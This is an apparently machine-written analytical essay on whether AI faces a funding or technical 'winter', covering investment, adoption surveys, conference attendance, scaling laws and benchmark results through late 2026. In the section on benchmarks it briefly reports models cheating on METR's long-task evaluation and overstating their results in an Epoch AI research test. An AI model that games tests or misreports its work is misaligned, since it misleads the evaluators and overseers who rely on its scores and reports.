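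Quid, the data company that compiles the series, keeps adding companies to its database, and Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) warns that this can raise the figures for particular years. The total also depends on which companies call themselves AI companies. When the label attracts money, ordinary software firms adopt it and the total grows. After the collapse of the 1980s, companies hid the AI in their products, so a count like this one would have made that slump look worse than it was.

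### Governments and the largest companies

In 2020, Steve Hanson advised watching government funding. American civilian agencies increased their budgets for AI research from about $0.6 billion in 2018 to $1.7 billion in 2022, according to an earlier edition of the Stanford review. European governments were also spending more. Stanford HAI found that 28% of Britain's public commitments to AI since 2013 came in 2024, as did 40% of Germany's.

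Government money now makes up a much smaller share of AI funding than DARPA's did in the 1980s. The US government awarded about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants over the twelve years to 2024, and private investors put fourteen times as much into American AI companies in 2025 alone. Cuts in government funding would still hurt universities, which depend on grants, but could no longer cause a field-wide winter on their own.

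Private investment figures also leave out the largest technology companies' own capital spending. The accounts of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta show that they spent a combined total of roughly $150 billion in each of 2022 and 2023, $230 billion in 2024 and close to $400 billion in 2025. At the start of 2026 the four planned to spend about $650 billion that year. Data centres account for most of the growth, but not all of the spending is for AI, since Amazon's share includes warehouses. The companies' spending held steady during the two years when investors cut back on start-ups, largely because they could pay for it with income from advertising, shopping and cloud computing.

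### Why investment fell in 2022 and 2023

The US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from almost zero in March 2022 to more than 5% by mid-2023. Higher rates hurt start-ups badly because their investors wait years for a profit. A stake that will pay $100 million in ten years is worth about $91 million today to someone who could earn 1% a year elsewhere, but only about $61 million to someone who could earn 5%. Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence (estimated)* (2025) cautions that interest rates and the mood of the market can move AI investment independently of developments in AI.

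Venture funding for companies of all kinds fell much further than AI funding. Crunchbase, a firm that tracks start-ups, put it at about $680 billion in 2021 and $285 billion in 2023, a fall of 58%. Crunchbase and Quid count differently, but the gap between 58% and Quid's 28% for AI is too wide to be explained by that alone. If investors had turned against AI in particular, AI funding should have fallen further than the rest.

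The release of ChatGPT helped AI investment, however. Funding for generative AI, which produces text or images, was less than $4 billion in 2022. It rose to about $28.6 billion in 2023, the first full year after the release, judging by Stanford HAI's figures. Private investment in all other AI fell by about 30% that year, compared with a 38% fall in venture funding as a whole. Most AI companies therefore had nearly as bad a year as other start-ups, but the growth in generative AI funding masked this in the total. Someone who said in the summer of 2022 that money was leaving AI would have been right, but could not have known that ChatGPT would be released a few months later.

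The recovery was also stronger in AI than elsewhere. TechBriefly's *Mega deals dominate AI landscape with 163 billion in 2025* (2026) reports that AI funding rose from $65 billion in 2023 to $114 billion in 2024 and $211 billion in 2025, according to Crunchbase. AI received half of the world's venture capital in 2025, up from less than a quarter two years earlier.

### Was healthcare an early signal?

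If healthcare gave early warning for the whole field, investment should fall there first and then fall by a similar amount across AI as a whole. Healthcare should probably recover first too. This can be tested with figures from Rock Health, an American investment and research firm that tracks venture funding for digital health in the United States. Rock Health's *H1 2026 funding and market overview* (2026) gives the totals for 2023 and 2024, Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26* (2026) gives the total for 2025, and Rock Health's previous reviews give the earlier totals.

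| Year | Private AI investment, $ billion | As % of 2021 | US digital-health funding, $ billion | As % of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 145.4 | 100 | 29.2 | 100 |
| 2022 | 113.0 | 78 | 15.3 | 52 |
| 2023 | 104.3 | 72 | 10.9 | 37 |
| 2024 | 151.5 | 104 | 10.5 | 36 |
| 2025 | 344.7 | 237 | 14.2 | 49 |

Investment in AI and in digital health roughly doubled in 2021 and peaked that year, so digital health did not turn down a year before AI, though yearly totals could hide a lead of a few months. Digital health investment then fell more than twice as far as AI investment. In 2024 AI investment grew by 45% while digital health investment slipped again. Digital health started to recover only in 2025, a year after AI, in what Rock Health describes as an "AI-powered rebound", so if either series led the other, AI led the recovery.

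Digital health declined for reasons specific to the sector. Lockdowns had pushed patients towards video appointments, and investors had paid for growth that stopped when clinics reopened. Babylon collapsed and Watson Health was sold during a severe sector downturn, which may be why the two events looked like part of a wider decline in AI.

AI companies have since come to receive most digital-health funding. By Rock Health's count, their share rose from 37% in 2024 to 54% in 2025. Their funding roughly doubled, from $3.9 billion to $7.7 billion, while funding for other companies stayed at about $6.5 billion. The growth in 2025 therefore came from AI, the technology whose failures had supposedly put investors off. Even eMed, which had bought Babylon's British practice, raised $200 million in the first half of 2026, although the money was for treatment with weight-loss drugs.

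The recovery is concentrated in a few companies. HealthLeaders (2026) reports that the number of deals fell from 509 in 2024 to 482 in 2025, while the average deal grew from $20.7 million to $29.3 million. Total funding would have fallen without the nine companies that raised the most, according to Rock Health's *2025 year-end digital health funding overview*. In the first half of 2026, funding reached $7.4 billion, $1 billion more than a year earlier, with almost the same number of deals.

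Rock Health stopped labelling start-ups "AI-enabled" in 2026 because nearly all of them now use AI, whereas companies in the 1980s dropped the AI label because the technology had become an embarrassment. Dropping the label can therefore be an early signal of either situation, and only the funding shows which.

The comparison is limited because it covers one downturn and sets American health start-ups, many of which barely used AI before 2023, against AI companies worldwide. But in 2025, American digital health raised only about 4% as much as private AI companies did. If all of that money had disappeared, the total for AI would hardly have changed, so health care could start a wider slump only by changing the minds of investors in other industries. The figures for 2022 to 2025 show no sign that this happened.

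### Surveys of failed projects

Articles about a coming AI winter often quote alarming failure rates. Three well-known ones come from *Winning With AI* (2019), by MIT Sloan Management Review and the Boston Consulting Group (BCG); a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, on why AI projects fail; and *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by a group at MIT called NANDA. *Firm Data on AI* (February 2026), by Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero and colleagues, is a much better survey.

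| Survey | Sample | What it reported | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Sloan and BCG, 2019 | More than 2,500 executives | 7 in 10 companies had seen little or no effect from AI | Many companies had only just started |
| RAND, 2024 | Interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers | More than 80% of AI projects fail | RAND took the figure from elsewhere and did not measure it |
| NANDA, 2025 | 52 interviews, 153 questionnaires from conferences, about 300 public projects | 95% of organisations get no return | The 95% includes organisations that never tried the tools |
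| Yotzov and colleagues, 2026 | Almost 6,000 executives in four countries | More than 80% of firms saw no effect on productivity or jobs in three years | Executives had to estimate the effect on a whole firm |

Each survey defined failure differently, so the figures in the column, from 70% to 95%, do not show a worsening trend. In the 2019 survey, failure meant no noticeable gain so far. About three in five companies that had invested heavily in AI did report gains.

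NANDA's 95% failure figure unsettled investors when newspapers reported it in August 2025. It refers to AI tools built or adapted for a particular business. About 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had tried one out and 5% had put one into lasting use with a measurable benefit, so about a quarter of those that ran a trial succeeded. More organisations, roughly 40%, had adopted general chatbots such as ChatGPT. NANDA was developing technology for connecting AI agents, and its report recommended systems of that kind.

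RAND's interviews are more useful than the failure rate that made them famous. The engineers most often blamed leaders for misunderstanding, or failing to explain, which problem the AI was supposed to solve. More accurate models would not fix that, and people made the same complaint long before deep learning.

Ordinary software projects also fail often. The Standish Group, a consultancy that has published failure rates since 1994, reported in 2020 that 31% of software projects succeeded, 19% failed outright and 50% finished late, over budget or without everything the customer had ordered. The failure rate is therefore 19%, or 69% if that last group counts as failures. Researchers have criticised Standish for judging projects against their original estimates, which may have been unrealistic. Khaled El Emam and Günes Koru, who surveyed managers in 2005 and 2007, found that between 26% and 34%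 of projects were cancelled or unsuccessful. The figure RAND borrowed would mean that AI projects fail at about twice the usual rate. That is plausible for a new technology, but nobody has measured both kinds of project in the same way.

A high failure rate also doesn't have to drive buyers away. If a company runs 20 trials at $50,000 each, it spends $1 million. If 19 fail and the other saves $2 million, the company has doubled its money with a 95% failure rate. This arithmetic supports John McDermott's 1984 argument. Failure becomes dangerous when each attempt costs as much as MD Anderson's $62 million project with IBM.

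*Firm Data on AI* is harder for optimists to dismiss because Yotzov and colleagues surveyed representative samples of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, yet most noticed no effect. One reason is that executives used it for only an hour and a half a week on average. Another is that large gains in one job can be hard to notice in a company's total output. Stanford HAI cites studies in which AI raised output in software development by 26%. If developers are 5% of a firm's staff, that adds about 1.3% to the whole firm's output, which few executives could distinguish from an ordinary good year. Those surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, a respectable gain but a small one compared with the sums investors have committed.

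Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*, cites a June 2025 prediction by Gartner that companies will cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value and weak controls. Gartner made the prediction before the much more capable agents of 2026 came out. Even if it comes true, more than half of the projects could survive.

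### How many businesses use AI

Companies giving up on AI altogether would be a better sign of a winter than failed projects. The consultancy McKinsey has surveyed organisations about their use of AI every year since 2017. In 2019, 58% of the organisations surveyed used AI in at least one part of their business. The figure then stayed between 50% and 56% until 2023, before reaching 78% in 2024 and 88% in 2025. Stanford HAI reports the 2025 figure.

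This is some of the best evidence for the pessimists' view, though they seldom cite it. In McKinsey's survey, business use of AI stopped growing for four years, at the height of the talk about a winter. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, also found that about 8% of businesses with at least ten employees used AI in both 2021 and 2023. The share then rose to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. Adoption stalled, but there is no sign that companies abandoned AI in large numbers.

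McKinsey's figure of 88% is far above Eurostat's 20% mostly because the two surveys reach different companies. McKinsey's respondents choose to take part and often work at large companies, and McKinsey counts a company as using AI if even one department does. Eurostat samples firms of every size except the smallest. The wording of the question also affects the result. The US Census Bureau used to ask whether a business used AI in producing goods or services, and by autumn 2025 about 10% said yes. When it began asking about use in any business function, the share rose to about 17%. Only comparisons within one survey, with the same question, can show whether use is growing. All three surveys showed growth after 2023.

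Use is also a poor measure of revenue. Stanford HAI reports an estimate that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers by early 2026, beyond what they paid for it. Most of them paid little or nothing. People are unlikely to give up something so useful, but the value they get for free doesn't help AI companies repay their investors.

### The fall in AI shares

In August 2026 five economists at the European Central Bank (ECB), writing in a personal capacity, argued that share prices would probably fall even if AI succeeded. *The AI boom* (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that nobody knows how profitable a new technology will be. A shareholder can lose no more than the price of the share but might gain many times as much, so high prices can be reasonable at first. While only a few companies depend on the technology, investors can protect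 themselves by owning shares in other businesses. Once the whole economy depends on it, those shares carry the same risk. Investors then want a higher return and will pay less for the same profits, so prices fall unless profits grow fast enough to make up for it.

This would explain why railways, electricity and the internet all changed the world but lost many investors a lot of money. But each of those technologies succeeded, so we can't tell from them how often the technology behind a boom fails. Andersson and colleagues also say that nobody can know the timing in advance, and their argument is about share prices, not AI funding.

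Prices peaked on 6 October. *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (John, 2026) describes a mid-November Bank of America survey of 169 investors who together managed $461 billion. The share who held more technology stocks than the market average, minus the share who held fewer, dropped from 37% to 12% in a month. A record 38% thought companies were investing too much. More than half expected one of the giant data-centre owners, such as Amazon or Microsoft, to announce a spending cut within six months. Asked where a debt crisis was most likely to begin, 38% chose those companies' bonds, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026). Only 3% expected a recession, and investors on balance still held more technology stocks than usual.

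The worst day was 20 November, when the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 5.3%. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, fell 14% after reports that regulators were examining its accounts, leaving it more than 40% below its peak, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). Troise and Veiga (2026) reported in *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026* that the S&P 500, a broader index of large American companies, was more than 10% below its October record.

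Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had gone public the day before. It priced its shares at $83 and sold about $81 billion of them, more than private investors had put into all the world's AI companies in 2020. The price rose 17% on the first day and fell 8.5% on the second. It dropped below $83 within a week, but by 4 December it was about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune. Investors had doubts about what AI companies were worth but were still willing to supply enormous sums.

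Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reports that AI shares had recovered some of their losses by the start of December. They fell again on 4 December after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets for the quarter. The Nasdaq lost 2.4% that day but remained about 7% above its 20 November level. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) attributes the fall partly to a report that Nvidia would file its quarterly accounts late.

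Some of Nvidia's troubles are specific to the company, including an inquiry into how its advanced chips reached China. Interest rates are also rising, as they did in 2022, but this fall in share prices is more specific to AI than the one in 2022. On 4 December more companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell, and the index dropped only because AI companies are so large. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) attributes the deeper worry to doubts about whether AI can produce enough profit to justify the spending on chips and data centres.

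### Could funding still collapse?

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, quantified that worry in 2024. Nvidia was on course to sell about $150 billion of data-centre chips a year. Cahn doubled this to cover buildings, power and other data-centre costs, then doubled it again so that the companies using the computers could make a normal profit. Customers would therefore have to pay about $600 billion a year for AI products, many times what they were paying then. By late 2026 Cahn was arguing that markets no longer tracked AI capabilities. November is an example, since AI shares fell steeply in the same month that a model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If Cahn is right, better AI won't necessarily prevent a financial collapse.

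The case for expecting an AI winter rests on how companies have paid for the boom. Minevich (2026), in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*, describes a loop in which chipmakers invest in AI developers that buy their chips, and cloud companies invest in developers that rent their computers. The investments return as sales, so demand can look stronger than it would if outside customers paid for everything. Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $105 billion in lease payments for a data centre built for OpenAI, so if OpenAI could not pay, Nvidia would owe its rent as well as lose a customer.

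Much of the new money is debt, which lenders expect to be repaid on a fixed date. Shareholders can wait for a slow technology, as Alphabet did with Waymo. Morgan Stanley expects companies to issue nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, more than twice the previous year's total. In October the yield on some bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, passed 16%, a level that usually means lenders fear they won't be repaid. Andersson and colleagues add that governments and central banks have less room to soften a crash than they had in 2000.

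Funding is also concentrated in a few large deals. In 2025, 28 of some 5,500 private deals were worth more than $1 billion each, and OpenAI's $40 billion round alone made up 12% of the year's total. If a few investors changed their minds, they could therefore cut AI funding as DARPA did in the 1980s. Research would suffer quickly, because the companies that make the leading models need this money for computing. OpenAI has promised Oracle an average of $60 billion a year for five years from 2027. Private investment in generative AI worldwide was only $33.9 billion in 2024, so if funding returned to that level, companies would be unable to keep such promises.

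The decline may have started. AI companies raised $239.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $153.1 billion in the second and $103.3 billion in the third, according to a tracker Minevich cites.

The main reply to this case is the scale of investment. Even the third quarter's total is close to what Stanford recorded for the whole of 2023, although the two sources count differently. Private investment could fall by half from its 2025 level and still exceed that of every earlier year. It would have to fall by 70% to return to the low point of 2023, and stay there for years to meet the funding test for a winter. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon remain very profitable and could continue with less ambitious plans. They could also hire the researchers and buy the data centres of companies that failed.

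Stringham, a consultant who helps companies adopt AI and so has an interest in the answer, sees the investors' doubts as a useful correction. In Stringham's view, AI is many products at different stages, and buyers will drop the ones that don't pay but keep document processing and software testing, where the savings are easy to see. Minevich largely agrees about the technology, and compares the data centres to the fibre-optic cables of the late 1990s, which ruined many of the people who paid for them but later carried the internet.

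The reply is convincing about AI in use but less so about frontier research. A bank that saves money with AI has no reason to stop when Nvidia's shares fall, whereas a developer that has promised to spend more than it earns depends on new money every year. A long fall in funding is therefore a more serious possibility than in 2018, when far less of the field relied on borrowing. It would also have a different cause from the one people feared then. Failed products played little part in the 2026 sell-off, which began with doubts about whether working products can earn back what they cost.

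## Research activity and technical progress

"Winter" can also mean that researchers leave the field or that AI systems stop improving. Neither happened between 2018 and 2023, although several figures people cite as evidence of this are easy to misread.

### Did people leave the field?

The attendance figures below come from NeurIPS (2025), the largest AI research conference. The doctorate figures come from Stanford HAI and cover graduates in the United States and Canada who took jobs in universities, companies or government.

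| Year | People at NeurIPS | New AI doctorates |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3,852 | 123 |
| 2016 | 5,231 | 201 |
| 2017 | 8,008 | 178 |
| 2018 | 8,648 | 238 |
| 2019 | 13,000 | 249 |
| 2020 | 22,823 (online) | 219 |
| 2021 | 17,091 (online) | 281 |
| 2022 | 15,390 | 362 |
| 2023 | 16,382 | 388 |
| 2024 | 19,756 | 442 |
| 2025 | about 26,382 | – |

Attendance grew by half in 2019, the year after Piekniewski's warning. It fell by a third between 2020 and 2022, but the organisers had moved the conference online for two years, when anyone could attend without paying for a flight. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026) warns that online and hybrid meetings make the years hard to compare. Comparing 2019 with 2025 is safer because only about 2,400 people registered to attend online in 2025. In-person attendance nearly doubled between those years.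 Some attendees were recruiters, as at the AI conferences of the 1980s, but researchers also submitted 21,575 papers in 2025.

The number of doctorates is harder to inflate, but it responds slowly to changes in the field. A doctorate usually takes five or six years, so most of the 2024 graduates began around 2018 or 2019, when the warnings were at their height. There were 78% more graduates in 2024 than in 2019. The count also depends heavily on the definition of AI. American universities awarded about 6,000 doctorates in 2024 in subjects on a White House list related to AI software, which includes computer programming and applied mathematics. That is more than thirteen times the number in the table.

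The least encouraging detail is that industry's demand for new AI PhDs was almost flat during a boom. Companies hired 280 in 2022 and 288 in 2024, though they also hire many people without a doctorate. University hires rose from 79 to 145 over the same period, which was good news for universities and the reverse of what Schank had feared in 1984.

Stanford HAI counted about 102,000 AI papers in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, an average growth of nearly 9% a year. Growth in 2024 was slower, at 6.3%. Software sorts the papers by their titles and abstracts, and it now labels 41% of computer science papers as AI. Some of the growth must come from researchers who now call their work AI but would once have called it statistics or image processing. After the 1980s, researchers instead gave AI work other names, so a count of papers can exaggerate both a boom and a slump.

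Paper counts can also miss research that companies do not publish. Industry produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only 6 of the top 100 of 2024. Yet it made 87 of the 95 "notable" AI models that the research group Epoch AI listed for 2025. The number of models listed is one of the few counts to have fallen, from 119 for 2023 to 95 for 2025, but Epoch AI chooses the models by hand and keeps adding older ones.

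In an earlier edition of its review, Stanford HAI found that the share of American job advertisements asking for AI skills fell from 2.0% in 2022 to 1.6% in 2023, when technology companies were laying off staff. By 2025 the share had reached 2.6%, according to Stanford HAI. About 259,000 of that year's AI advertisements asked for Python, the field's main programming language, roughly five times as many as in 2013–15. But the skills counted as AI include ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, so the total includes advertisements for marketing staff who can use a chatbot as well as for AI researchers.

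Individual countries can still lose people while the field grows. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, mostly in recent years. Computer science enrolment at four-year American universities also fell by 11% between 2024 and 2025. Stanford HAI links this to a weaker market for junior programmers, whose tasks AI can now often do. If that is right, students are avoiding the subject partly because AI works, which is the opposite of what happened in the 1980s.

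### What ten times the computation buys

Piekniewski's technical claim was that deep learning was gaining less and less from additional computation. Twenty months later, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured how much language models improved with more computation in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its loss is its average error across tokens. The error for each token is the natural logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3 means the model's uncertainty is about the same as in a choice between 20 equally likely tokens, because e³ is about 20.

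Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. As long as the model and its data grew together, the loss followed a simple rule:

> loss is proportional to computation^(−0.050)

Ten times the computation therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. Suppose a model starts with a loss of 3:

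| Computation | Loss | Equally likely choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 20 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 14 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 8 |

Each row uses ten times as much computation as the one above and reduces the loss by less. Halving the loss would take about a million times the computation (2²⁰). Piekniewski had also asked whether networks with a thousand times as many parameters were a thousand times as capable. By the same paper's figures, a thousand times the parameters cuts the loss by 41% if there is enough data. So he was right that returns diminish, and Kaplan and colleagues agreed.

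He was less right about data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best use of ten times the computation was a model about five times larger, trained on only about twice as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the model and its data should instead grow at about the same rate, so ten times the computation calls for roughly three times the text. The internet supplied enough text for several years, but it may not for much longer. Stanford HAI cites a projection that developers will use up the available human writing between 2026 and 2032, and finds no definitive evidence that text written by AI can fully replace it in the first stage of training.

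The scaling rule is a curve fitted to experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local model because the slope differs from one setting to another. The trend must also end at some point, since no model can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues guessed that their trends would break down at or before a loss of about 1.7 and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten.

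### Why abilities grew anyway

A language model can become much more capable while its loss falls only slightly, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose that 100 tokens in a million are answers to arithmetic problems. A model that can only guess gives each right answer a probability of one in a thousand, so its loss on each is 6.9. If the model learns arithmetic, its loss on those tokens falls almost to zero, but the average over the whole million falls by only 0.0007, which hardly anyone would notice on a chart of the loss.

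*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes a proposal that the scaling rule may arise because models learn many separate tasks, a few very common in text and most rare. Learning the common ones, such as basic grammar, lowers the loss quickly. Learning the rare ones barely changes it, though they include much of what people will pay for. The proposal isn't settled, and the paper questions how well some of the simplified models behind such theories represent real language. Kaplan and colleagues had already made the general point by comparing the loss to economic growth, a smooth total that doesn't show which technologies produced it.

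Long tasks also magnify small gains in accuracy. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time and can't correct its mistakes will finish a ten-step task about 35% of the time. Raising its accuracy to 99% per step increases that to about 90%.

Diminishing returns did make each improvement more expensive. If one 11% cut in the loss costs $10 million, the next costs $100 million and the one after that $1 billion, unless chips or methods improve. Developers could afford several such steps because the first were cheap, but few can pay for another now that a family of models reportedly costs $10 billion to train. They have also found other ways to improve models. OLMo 3.1 Think has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but matches it on several benchmarks, which Stanford HAI attributes to careful selection and cleaning of the data.

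### Advances and failures in the same years

| Year | Technical results | Product failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Google's BERT set records on language tests | Uber's test car killed a pedestrian, and leaked slides described bad advice from Watson for Oncology |
| 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2 wrote coherent paragraphs | General Motors missed its date for driverless taxis |
| 2020 | GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 | Uber gave up its driverless-car unit |
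| 2021 | OpenAI's DALL-E drew pictures from written descriptions | Michigan published its test of Epic's sepsis alarm, and Zillow stopped buying houses |
| 2022 | DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT | IBM agreed to sell most of Watson Health, and Argo AI closed |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | Babylon became insolvent, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits |

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, but it could translate, answer questions or write simple code after seeing a few examples in the user's request. Until then, developers had usually needed to train a model separately for each job. AlphaFold 2, from Google's DeepMind, predicted the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences, a problem that biologists had worked on for fifty years. In a blind test in 2020, many of its predictions were about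 as accurate as laboratory measurements.

Technical advances and commercial failures sometimes came within weeks of each other. DeepMind announced the AlphaFold result a week before Uber gave up its driverless cars, and OpenAI released ChatGPT five weeks after the driverless-car company Argo AI closed. Someone who read only business news could easily have thought that AI was failing at a time when a biologist could have thought it was succeeding.

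Product failures and technical progress could coincide because a product often fails years after its makers chose its methods. Watson's design dated from before 2011, and Babylon's doctors were typing probabilities into a graph in 2018. The collapse of these businesses in 2022 and 2023 was better evidence about the AI of the previous decade than about the AI that laboratories were building at the time. Driverless cars are the exception, since their developers kept adopting new methods.

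To tell whether AI systems stopped improving, one needs a test that researchers repeat over several years, because a list of famous advances is as selective as a list of famous failures.

### Where progress stands in late 2026

The longest useful series comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It pays skilled programmers to do software tasks and times them, then gives the same tasks to AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers fit a curve to each model's results to find the length of task at which it would succeed half the time. This "time horizon" is the time a person needs for the task, not the time the model runs. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives the leading time horizon for each year.

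| Year | Model | Length of task it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the length of tasks AI models could complete, measured by how long they take people, had doubled about every seven months since 2019, the year after Piekniewski's warning of an AI winter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports that, by October 2026, METR's fit for models since 2023 gave a doubling time of about 129 days.

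The series is now running out of long tasks. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because few of its tasks are that long. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often cheated. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR (2026) regarded neither figure as robust. The lower figure is slightly below Opus 4.6's result, but that does not by itself show a plateau, because a test can stop registering progress when it runs out of hard questions, as ImageNet did before 2018.

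Newer, harder tests show no such pause. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions from many disciplines, Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% in January 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2. That model could use software tools, which may account for part of the gain. Scores rose even faster on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026, and its successor Fable 5 scored 88% within months, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

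High scores can mislead if the answers have leaked into the training data. A leak can't explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026, because there was no earlier proof to leak. Alpöge guided the approach but said Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

These results show that AI systems kept getting better at measured tasks throughout the period of the warnings and have improved faster since, which rules out a technical plateau up to now. A plateau could still come in 2027, and the results cover software and mathematics much better than work whose answers can't be checked automatically.

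### What the models still do badly

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weak evidence of inventiveness.

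*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar result. Researchers gave AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and a large computing budget. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected their work.

Both tests involve too few projects to show how often agents would fail, but they do show a gap between solving a problem that someone has already defined and deciding what is worth trying. That gap counts against forecasts that AI will soon improve itself without people. The tests aren't evidence of a plateau, which would require later models to do no better on the same kind of test.

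Good scores can also exaggerate how useful a model is at work. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) mentions that software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed a popular coding benchmark. The code worked, but it was poor or ignored the project's conventions. METR also urges caution about its own figures because its tasks come with complete instructions and clear criteria for success, which makes them more like a new freelancer's work than a long-time employee's.

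### Why better models take years to pay off

A product can stay unprofitable while its model improves, often because the model is still not reliable enough. Suppose an employee takes 30 minutes to write a report and 20 minutes to check one written by AI, and must rewrite 5% of the AI's reports from scratch. With the AI, the average is 21.5 minutes per report, a saving of 28%. A model that makes a fifth as many mistakes reduces the average only to 20.3 minutes, because someone still has to check every report. The large saving comes when the model is reliable enough that nobody needs to check. Until then, benchmark scores can rise for years with little effect on the customer's costs.

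How soon people can stop checking an AI system's work depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A clumsy sentence in an email does little harm, so people adopted chatbots quickly. By Stanford HAI's count, generative AI reached about 53% of its potential users within three years of ChatGPT, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Driverless cars and medical AI needed far more testing because a missed pedestrian or a wrong dose can kill someone.

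Companies also have to fit AI into their work, and they have been slower to do so than individuals. In 2025, about two thirds or more of the organisations in McKinsey's survey used no AI agents in computing support, even though it was one of the functions that used them most. An agent needs access to records and permission to change things, and someone has to take responsibility for what it does.

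Economists have seen such delays before with general-purpose technologies, those that many industries can use, such as steam power and electricity. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) describes how slowly American factories gained from electric power. Public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the same shafts and belts. The big gains came in the 1920s, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their factories around the flow of work.

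Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) why measured productivity may fall at first when companies adopt AI. Suppose 5 of a company's 100 employees spend a year reorganising its records so that AI can use them. Statisticians count those employees' wages as a cost but don't count the reorganised records as output, so productivity seems to drop by about 5%. The gain appears only later, when the rest of the staff can work faster.

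This argument fits AI reasonably well. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* lists productivity gains of 14% to 26% in customer support and software development, while most executives have seen no company-wide effect. But a delay alone proves nothing, since a useless technology would also fail to raise productivity in its early years. The same article reports weaker or even negative effects in tasks that require more judgement. More reorganisation won't help if the model isn't good enough at the task.

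The argument is also more comforting for society than for investors. If AI develops as electricity did, the largest gains could come decades after the first useful products, but the companies borrowing to build data centres have to repay their loans much sooner.
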